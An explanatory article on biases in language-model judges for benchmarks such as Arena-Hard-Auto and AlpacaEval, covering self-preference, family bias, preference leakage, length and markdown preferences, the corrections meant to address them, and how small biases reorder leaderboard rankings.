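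Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.09 for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18.

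A further analysis of all ten judges, which allowed the bias to vary by judge, found no significant self-preference on average. But the estimated spread between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated, so some judges may favour their own text while others are biased against it.

Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But all selections consist of sentences from the same list, in random order, so a judge's own selection is hardly more predictable, word for word, than any other. The experiment removes the difference in predictability that Wataoka and colleagues measured, so their explanation would also predict little or no self-preference here.

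A second experiment used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. The judge saw each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, while their true source made no significant difference. Six judges both raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "other" label.

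The effect was smaller and less uniform when the judges rated full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024 on XSUM, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their label, even when the labels were wrong. On CNN/DailyMail, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels had no clear effect.

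A benchmark that hides which model wrote each answer avoids this problem, except perhaps when an answer names the model. The label experiments show how judges react to information about authorship, but not that judges work out the author from the text.

### Shared mistakes

A judge that accepts mistakes it would make itself, whichever model makes them, can still distort a ranking if some candidates make those mistakes more often than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to the judge's own.

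Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the authors measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to all options. In a simplified example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 79%, κ is about 0.4.

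Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges marked the open-ended answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

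All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for several smaller judges. The control is imperfect, because a model's multiple-choice accuracy can differ from its accuracy on open questions. But the result suggests that judges overrate some weak answers more than others, which can change the order of the candidates. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

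Arena-Hard-Auto has the judge write its own answer first and compare the candidates' answers with it, which could strengthen this effect. On problems the judge can solve, this should make its verdicts more accurate, as it did in MT-Bench when GPT-4 was given its own solutions for reference. But when the judge gets a problem wrong, it compares the candidates with a mistaken answer, so it will tend to favour one that made the same mistake over one that answered correctly.

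On open-ended tasks, the judge might also mark down a good answer for taking a different approach from its own. Models from the judge's family and models trained on its outputs would probably benefit most, since they are the most likely to answer as it does. No published experiment seems to isolate this effect. An experiment could do so by having the same judge grade the same answers with and without the instruction, and checking which candidates gain.

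### Model families

Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whose regression compares judges' scores with human ones, also estimated how much judges favour other models from their own family. GPT and Claude judges gave these models higher scores than the human ratings could explain, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

All the judges in the GPT and Claude families reportedly favoured related models. Claude-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet did so despite showing almost no preference for their own answers, so these two can't have favoured related models simply by mistaking the text for their own. Shared preferences about what makes a good answer are a more plausible explanation, and models from the same developer often have similar training data.

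The estimates held up after controlling for answer length, and when ratings from judges in a family left out of the analysis replaced the human scores. However, the analysis covered few models. The GPT result comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o rating each other, and the Claude result comes from three models. Random error in the human scores could also distort both these estimates and those of self-preference.

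The study also cautions that its method assumes people and judges share the same preferences for style and length. If a judge likes a style that people don't care about, and related models write in that style, the regression counts the difference as family bias. Those models gain on a leaderboard whether the judge favours their style or their family. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart, about the size of the estimated self-preference.

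### Models trained on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher or a related model later acts as the judge, the student may score well because it has picked up the judge's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three relationships between teacher and judge: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family.

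To test this, the researchers gave the same 30,000 prompts to three teacher models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. For each teacher, they trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on that teacher's answers. These students started from versions that had not been through chat training, which reduced the risk that they had already learned from other models' answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

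For two teachers i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ · [ (W_ii − A_i) / A_i + (W_jj − A_j) / A_j ]

W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and A_i is that student's average win rate across the two judges. In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above it, a relative difference of 19.9%. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. This is about twice the 9.15 points by which each judge departs from the average.

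The table shows the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including further tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
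| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

All three pairs that include Gemini have clearly positive scores. Of the three pairs without it, only the pair of GPT-4o and Claude does. The score can't show which judge in a pair is biased, but three people also compared students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. Leakage was therefore common in these experiments, but its size depended heavily on the models.

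Li and colleagues compared the three relationships using Mistral students trained on the outputs of GPT-4o and Gemini. When the teachers judged these students, the score was 23.6%. To test the inherited relationship, they had the first students write answers and trained new students on those. The original teachers still favoured the new students, with scores of 19.3% when the prompts were the same as before and 22.3% when they were different, so an intermediate model did little to weaken the effect.

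Judges from the same family had lower scores. The score was 8.9% with the close relatives GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper attributes the second drop to differences in architecture and training data. The older models may also have been less able to tell the answers apart, which would lower the score whatever their preferences.

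Leakage also depended on how the student learned. Training it to reproduce the teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%. When the teacher only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. Showing the student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no leakage. When the training data combined a teacher's answers with human-written text or answers from other models, leakage grew with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

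The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to pick them out, the judges were right in 30% to 53% of cases, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer in 82.4% of cases. The answers therefore contained traces of the teacher, and the judges may have responded to these without being able to identify their source. When another model rewrote the answers in a different style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for part of the effect.

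Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was stronger on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 28.7% against 18.4% for the Mistral students. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena-Hard's questions are harder. Its instruction that the judge answer the question first may also contribute, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell, and for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini, leakage was stronger on AlpacaEval 2.0. Rewording Arena-Hard's judge prompt raised the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

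The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of three Vicuna models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote. Vicuna learned from the outputs of GPT models. The three models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, or four places in total, while GPT-4 Turbo itself ranked one place higher. They conclude that preference leakage can affect a real leaderboard even more than self-preference does.

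Three models and a difference of a third of a place are too little evidence for that conclusion. The comparison doesn't show how far unrelated models moved between the two lists, so shifts of one or two places may be normal. The leaderboards also use different prompts, so a model can do better on one for reasons unrelated to the judge. A proper test would have a judge from another family grade the same AlpacaEval answers. The paper describes regrading the whole leaderboard as too expensive, and few developers disclose which model's answers they trained on.

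### Benchmarks whose questions come from a model

Some benchmarks also use a language model to write the questions, which can favour that model even before any judging. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with seven models that wrote their own tests, including the answer keys, in mathematics and language understanding. A model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of all seven was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

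Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. If a model makes a mistake in the key and repeats it on the test, the mistake counts as a correct answer. Using human-written questions with a model's own key raised its relative accuracy by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Having the model reword human-written questions added only 0.021 and 0.006, and its tendency to choose topics it was good at added 0.025 and 0.008. These effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. Yuan and colleagues put the contribution of wrong keys at 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

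When a task has no answer key, the same model can write the test material and judge the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is the best possible.

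| Model that wrote the texts and judged | Gemini's rank | GPT-4.1's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model came first in its own benchmark. The bias score is a model's rank in its own benchmark minus its average rank in the other two, so a negative score means that the model favoured itself. The scores were −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude.

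These numbers probably overstate the bias of each individual model. Claude's average rank in the other two benchmarks is 1.67, but in both of them the judge's bias may have moved it ahead of Claude. If so, Claude would rank better in its own benchmark than in the others even if it judged without bias. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure self-preference relative to the other models and not against true quality.

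To separate the effect of the texts from the effect of judging, the researchers scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an independent program for rating translations, instead of the models themselves. The bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. The models therefore gained some advantage from their own texts alone, and more when they also judged. The two biases don't simply add up, however, because GPT-4.1's bias was −0.44 when it judged translations of human-written texts, larger than when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

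The texts seem to give an advantage because the models have a limited command of these languages. Of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% kept repeating short phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. Choosing the 50 most varied of the 200 texts reduced the bias from the test set. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the combined bias from writing and judging was at most 0.15 for every model.

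Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval are probably less exposed to this problem because their prompts are in English, and Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts come from real users. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with chat prompts and describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 had a bias of −0.21 in both languages and −0.22 in Bemba. A poor command of the language therefore cannot explain GPT-4.1's result, although the paper does not mark any of the chat results as statistically significant.

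## Answer length and formatting as a source of advantage

A judge that prefers long answers, or answers with many headings and lists, raises the score of every model that writes that way. Unlike self-preference and family bias, this advantage depends only on how a model writes and not on where it comes from, so a developer can gain it by adding one line of instructions or by tuning the model to the judge's preferences. The biases overlap when a judge prefers the style it writes in, because it then tends to favor its own answers and those of related models, but they can also work against each other.

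On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard of March 2024, which Dubois and colleagues reproduce, the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. It gave GPT-4-0613, an older model from the same line, a win rate of 15.8%. A model that Snorkel built on the open Mistral model got 34.9%, with answers more than twice as long on average. Family bias alone would have favoured GPT-4-0613. After the benchmark's correction for length, GPT-4-0613 scored 30.2% and Snorkel's model 30.0%.

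### How strongly judges prefer markdown and length

Isolating a preference for formatting requires changing the format while keeping the content the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of answers. Each pair presented the same content once in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and lists) and once in plain prose. Because one model wrote both versions, a preference between them can't be a preference for an author. Five judges compared each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always won.

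To test the effect of length, Soumik used 50 other pairs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score here is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
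| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik reads Claude's length score of −0.12 as a preference for concise answers, but it is a difference of only six verdicts out of 50, which chance could easily produce. The positive length scores are clearer. Content also affected every judge's verdicts. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges picked the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

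The judges' preference for markdown also varied with the subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o's preference switched to prose (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only 20 verdicts, but four of the five judges showed a much weaker preference for markdown in creative writing than in factual answers. Formatting should therefore matter more on a benchmark of technical prompts, such as Arena-Hard-Auto, than on one of stories and poems.

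Changing the judges' instructions reduced one preference but increased another. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, the markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to 0.26. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that their scores are a poor guide to how a newer judge would behave.

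### Asking a model for more detail

Li and colleagues tested whether such preferences change a benchmark score. They gave three models an extra instruction before each Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, such as one to explain things in as much detail as possible, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers as usual.

| Extra instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 78.6 | 23.1 |
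| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 80.0 | 25.6 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 74.5 | 22.0 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 61.7 | 18.0 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 68.2 | 17.1 |

Asking for detail raised Llama's score by 9 points and lengthened its answers from 606 to 834 tokens on average. The model itself had not changed, but its score moved from below the baseline model's 50 to above it. Gemini gained 1.4 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.5, which may be chance, since confidence intervals on this benchmark often extend two or three points to either side. The scores are comparable only within the experiment, since the leaderboard in the same paper lists Llama-3.1-70B at 55.7.

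The models already used plenty of markdown without being asked, and asking for more left Llama's score almost unchanged and lowered Gemini's by 4 points. Banning markdown lowered scores by 5 to 17 points, but it also made the answers 14% to 21% shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of markdown from that of length. The judge did not reward length alone either. Gemini's chatty answers were longer than its normal ones but scored 10 points lower.

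The experiment shows that a style instruction can change a score considerably, but it does not show that bias explains the whole change. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are hard and mostly technical, and more detailed answers to them may be better. Li and colleagues did not report human ratings of the different versions.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues had seen the same problem on AlpacaEval. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to be concise or to be detailed, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

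P(m wins) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ is the logistic function. The difference θ_m − θ_b is how much stronger the candidate m is than the baseline b. In the length term, Δ is the length of the candidate's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The weight φ_m sets how much length affects this candidate's chances. Because tanh levels off, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction, because a model may do better on some kinds of task than on others.

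The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the verdicts on all models in the leaderboard.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other weights for each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the existing scores unchanged.
3. Set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, calculate the probability of winning for each of the 805 instructions, and take the average.

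In an invented example, the instruction has neutral difficulty, the strength difference is −0.4 and the length weight is 0.8. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 · 0.76 = 0.21, and the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate under the concise and detailed instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rise in correlation with Chatbot Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98, has a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

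The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every weak answer to a few characters and leave the good ones whole. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win far more often at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ_m, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

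Ordinary changes in length can move the corrected score too. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey word limits and found that its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. At the best setting, this small model matched the score of Mistral Medium, a much stronger commercial model. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, which the correction is meant to preserve, since a limit can force a model to drop filler or useful content. But a developer could choose the length that scores best.

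The paper proposes stating a word limit in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49% of cases. This rule removes the reward for exceeding the limit, but the judge isn't shown the limit and can still prefer the longer of two answers within it.

### Style control in Arena-Hard-Auto

Li and colleagues extended the idea to formatting, using a method that Chatbot Arena had introduced for human votes. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length in tokens, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists per token.

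P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + w_1·Z_1 + w_2·Z_2 + w_3·Z_3 + w_4·Z_4 )

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each Z is the relative difference between the two answers on one feature f, which Li and colleagues then normalise:

Z = normalise( (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) )

Dividing the difference between two answers' token counts by their sum makes the same difference count for more when the answers are short. Twenty extra tokens give a ratio of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. Logistic regression fits the strengths β and the style weights w together, but the ranking uses only the strengths. The style weights are the same for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each candidate. Length had the largest weight of the four features.

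With style control, the unmodified Llama-3.1-70B scored 41.7, the detailed version 39.8, and the version with extra markdown 34.9. For all three models, every modified version scored lower than the normal one. The score for GPT-3.5 Turbo's normal answers, which are shorter than the baseline's, rose from 23.1 to 33.2 when style was controlled. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the controlled scores through length or markdown. Four simple instructions are limited evidence for such a strong claim, because a developer who wanted a higher score would try many more and keep whichever worked.

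Style control also raised Arena-Hard-Auto's rank correlation with a style-controlled version of Chatbot Arena from 94.9% to 98.6%. Part of this gain comes from applying style control to both rankings instead of only one. With style control on neither, the benchmark's correlation with the human ranking for hard prompts was already 96.7%, so the like-for-like improvement is about 2 points.

### What the corrections leave in the score

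Both methods correct only for the features someone has chosen to measure. An answer's tone, order of ideas and recurring phrases still count towards the model's estimated strength. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the Arena-Hard-Auto answers of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model in several ways, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Rewriting the answers sarcastically lowered the model's score by 96%, and rewriting them concisely lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer to make it wrong lowered the score by only 13%.

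The percentages are hard to compare because these changes differ in size. The sarcastic rewrite affected nearly every sentence, while the factual error in the published example affected one sentence of a long answer. The concise rewrite also dropped tips and explanations that a user might have wanted. The sarcastic example kept its headings and lists and was about as long as the original, so all four style features would have been nearly the same, and style control would have left almost the entire loss from sarcasm in place.

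Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the candidate models, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style decides the verdict, because each judge gave all its ratings and the verdict in one reply, with style as the last criterion listed. The style score may instead reflect the judge's overall assessment of the answer. The result is also weak evidence about whether judges prefer markdown, because the prompt defined good style as varied, friendly writing without unnecessary lists.

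Family bias is harder for these regressions to correct than length bias. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their method could handle a judge's bias towards its own outputs by adding it as another feature. But in a benchmark with one judge and one baseline, a feature for "same family as the judge" has the same value in every comparison involving a given candidate, so the regression cannot separate the model's strength from the judge's preference for its family. It can separate the effect of length because a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some prompts and shorter on others. A tone that a model uses in every answer is as difficult to correct for as family membership, even if someone finds a way to measure it.

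Correcting for length can increase the influence of family bias on the ranking. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-0613 rose 20 places after the correction. Its short answers had probably lowered its rank unfairly, but if the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also favoured its own family, the new score still includes that bias.

### Whether people share these preferences

Defenders of language-model judges usually argue that people also like long, well-organised answers, so a benchmark meant to predict human preference should reflect this. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because the human annotators in their data had similar biases. They began correcting for it when developers exploited the length bias more than Dubois and colleagues thought human biases would probably have allowed.

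Soumik's study suggests that judges favor markdown more than people do. Two annotators, one of them the author, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it rated most of the other pairs as ties and chose prose only 3% of the time. Two people are far too few to establish what readers want, especially since they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. But the margin of error is about 13 points, much smaller than the 40-point gap between them and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

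Judges and voters seem to reward something that tests with fixed answers don't measure. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 between Arena-Hard-Auto and LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and LiveBench was 0.65. Judges and voters could both be rewarding style, or helpfulness on open questions that LiveBench doesn't test.

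A preference for longer answers can mislead even when people share it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* accepts that some of the length bias may reflect a natural liking for detail, but notes that longer answers are more likely to contain errors, which human raters may overlook on difficult tasks. A user who wants to know which model is most pleasant to read can reasonably use an uncorrected ranking, while a developer comparing what two models can do would want a ranking that corrects for style.

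To measure a judge's style bias relative to human voters, researchers could fit the same style regression to the judge's verdicts and to human votes on the same answers. If the judge gave length or lists more weight than the voters did, the difference would be the bias.

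## How a small bias changes a model's rank

Neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often a point or less apart, so even a slight preference in the judge can change their order. Whether the order changes depends on the size of the gap and on how the benchmark turns verdicts into scores.

### Adding a bonus to the ranking model

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a candidate beats the baseline, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between their strengths. Suppose the judge also gives each model a fixed bonus, which is zero for models it does not favour. For a candidate m and a baseline b,

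ln( p / (1 − p) ) = (β_m − β_b) + (u_m − u_b)

Here p is the candidate's win rate, β is the strength an unbiased judge would find, and u is the bonus the judge adds. Chen, Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption in their DBG formula.

Suppose the judge gives a bonus of h to every model in its own family and none to other models. If the baseline comes from another family, candidates from the judge's family score h too high and the other candidates' scores are correct. In Arena-Hard-Auto, however, the judge (GPT-4-Turbo) and the baseline (GPT-4-0314) are both OpenAI models. The bonus cancels for OpenAI's candidates, because the baseline also receives it, and every other candidate scores h too low. The scores differ between the two cases, but the judge's family has the same advantage of h over other models in both, so switching to an outside baseline would not remove this bias from the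 ranking.

If a judge gives every model in its family the same bonus h, the order within the family doesn't change, and neither does the order among the models outside it. A family member overtakes an outside model only when the outside model is stronger by less than h. A judge that favours its own answers more than those of its relatives could also overtake them.

### An example from Arena-Hard-Auto

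On the 2024 leaderboard published by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini has a win rate of 74.9% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has 72.0%. Their log-odds are 1.09 and 0.94, a gap of about 0.15. If bias lowered Gemini's log-odds by 0.2, removing it raises them to 1.14 and the win rate to 75.8%, which puts Gemini ahead.

The table applies the same correction to the top seven models on that leaderboard. OpenAI's models keep their scores, and the others gain 0.2 in log-odds.

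| Model | Published win rate | Win rate without the assumed handicap | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3% | 82.4% | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.2% | 79.2% | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0% | 78.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 77.9% | 77.9% | 5 |
| Athene-70B | 77.6% | 80.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.9% | 74.9% | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 75.8% | 6 |

Six of the seven models change rank. Athene-70B, an open model from Nexusflow, moves from fifth to second place because the three OpenAI models directly above it were less than two points ahead.

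The handicap of 0.2 is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for this leaderboard. With it, the judge would pick an outsider's answer over an equally good answer from its own family 45% of the time instead of 50%. This size is plausible, since GPT-4 and human voters gave GPT-4 win rates that differ by 0.23 in log-odds in the data used by Wataoka and colleagues. But that figure is for GPT-4's own answers, not those of other models in its family, and mistakes by the voters could explain some of it.

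The formula is also only approximate for Arena-Hard-Auto. The benchmark uses five-level verdicts, so its published score is not a simple share of comparisons won. Averaging over prompts also makes the formula less accurate. For example, Gemini could reach 72% by winning 95% of comparisons on half the prompts and 49% on the other half. Removing a handicap of 0.2 from every prompt would then raise its win rate to only 74.9%, level with GPT-4o-mini, because Gemini would already be winning nearly every comparison on the easier prompts and could gain little there.

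### Single-answer grading

Single-answer grading has no baseline to cancel out any of the bias. If the judge adds 0.1 points to each of a model's answers, the model's average rises by 0.1 points and it overtakes any rival whose true lead is smaller than that.

Judges that compress the scale make the bonus count for more. In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, with a slope of β_j on the human score S and an own-answer bonus of γ_j, a better rival loses to the judge's own model whenever

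β_j · (S_rival − S_own) < γ_j

With the values from the paper's invented example, the judge would prefer its own answer even if humans had rated the other one up to 0.31 higher.

The bonuses in the real data were far smaller, but still about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so which of the two is the judge could determine which ranks first. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured themselves more on factual correctness than on most other qualities, so a benchmark that mainly grades correctness could be more biased than the overall estimate suggests.

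### What confidence intervals leave out

Bootstrap intervals account for random error but not for the judge's bias. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves the interval's width. Adding prompts does not reduce the bias, because the judge applies it to the new prompts as well.

Adding prompts can therefore make a wrong ranking look more certain. The published intervals run from 72.4 to 76.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 69.9 to 74.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They overlap, so a careful reader would treat the two models as tied. With 2,000 prompts instead of 500 and the same win rates, the intervals would be about 73.7 to 75.9 and 71.0 to 73.3. They would no longer overlap, and GPT-4o-mini would appear clearly better, even though Gemini would be the better model if the handicap were 0.2.

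The benchmark's separability would improve as well, since a biased judge can still be very consistent.

### How few verdicts decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how many verdicts they had to remove from a dataset for another model to rank first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each verdict contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the verdicts that most helped the leader and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order had changed.

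| Dataset | Who judged | Verdicts removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

Removing two human votes moved a GPT-4 Turbo preview from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo. Both votes were surprising losses for the preview, one to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

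Neither human nor model verdicts were consistently more fragile. Even when Huang and colleagues let models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, removing 75 of the 49,938 model verdicts changed which models shared first place.

These are worst cases. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the model-judged Chatbot Arena verdicts (about 500), the same model stayed first in all 100 trials. The small numbers also partly reflect how close the top models were. The effect of self-preference probably falls between the two tests, because its errors all favour the same models, unlike random ones, but are not concentrated in the most influential verdicts.

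On Arena-Hard-Auto, each candidate receives 1,000 verdicts, so if all verdicts count equally, each one changes the score by about 0.1 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, at the top of the table, are about 0.1 points apart. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini is about 29 verdicts, so a bias that made Gemini lose an extra 3% of its comparisons could explain it.

### The choice of baseline

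If the formula were exactly right, any baseline would produce the same ranking. Each candidate would have a fixed total of strength plus bonus, and changing the baseline would shift every candidate's log-odds by the same amount. This requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a model's rank depends on which model it is compared against. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, then ranked all 20 against each model in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and two lists agreed on 61% of positions on average.

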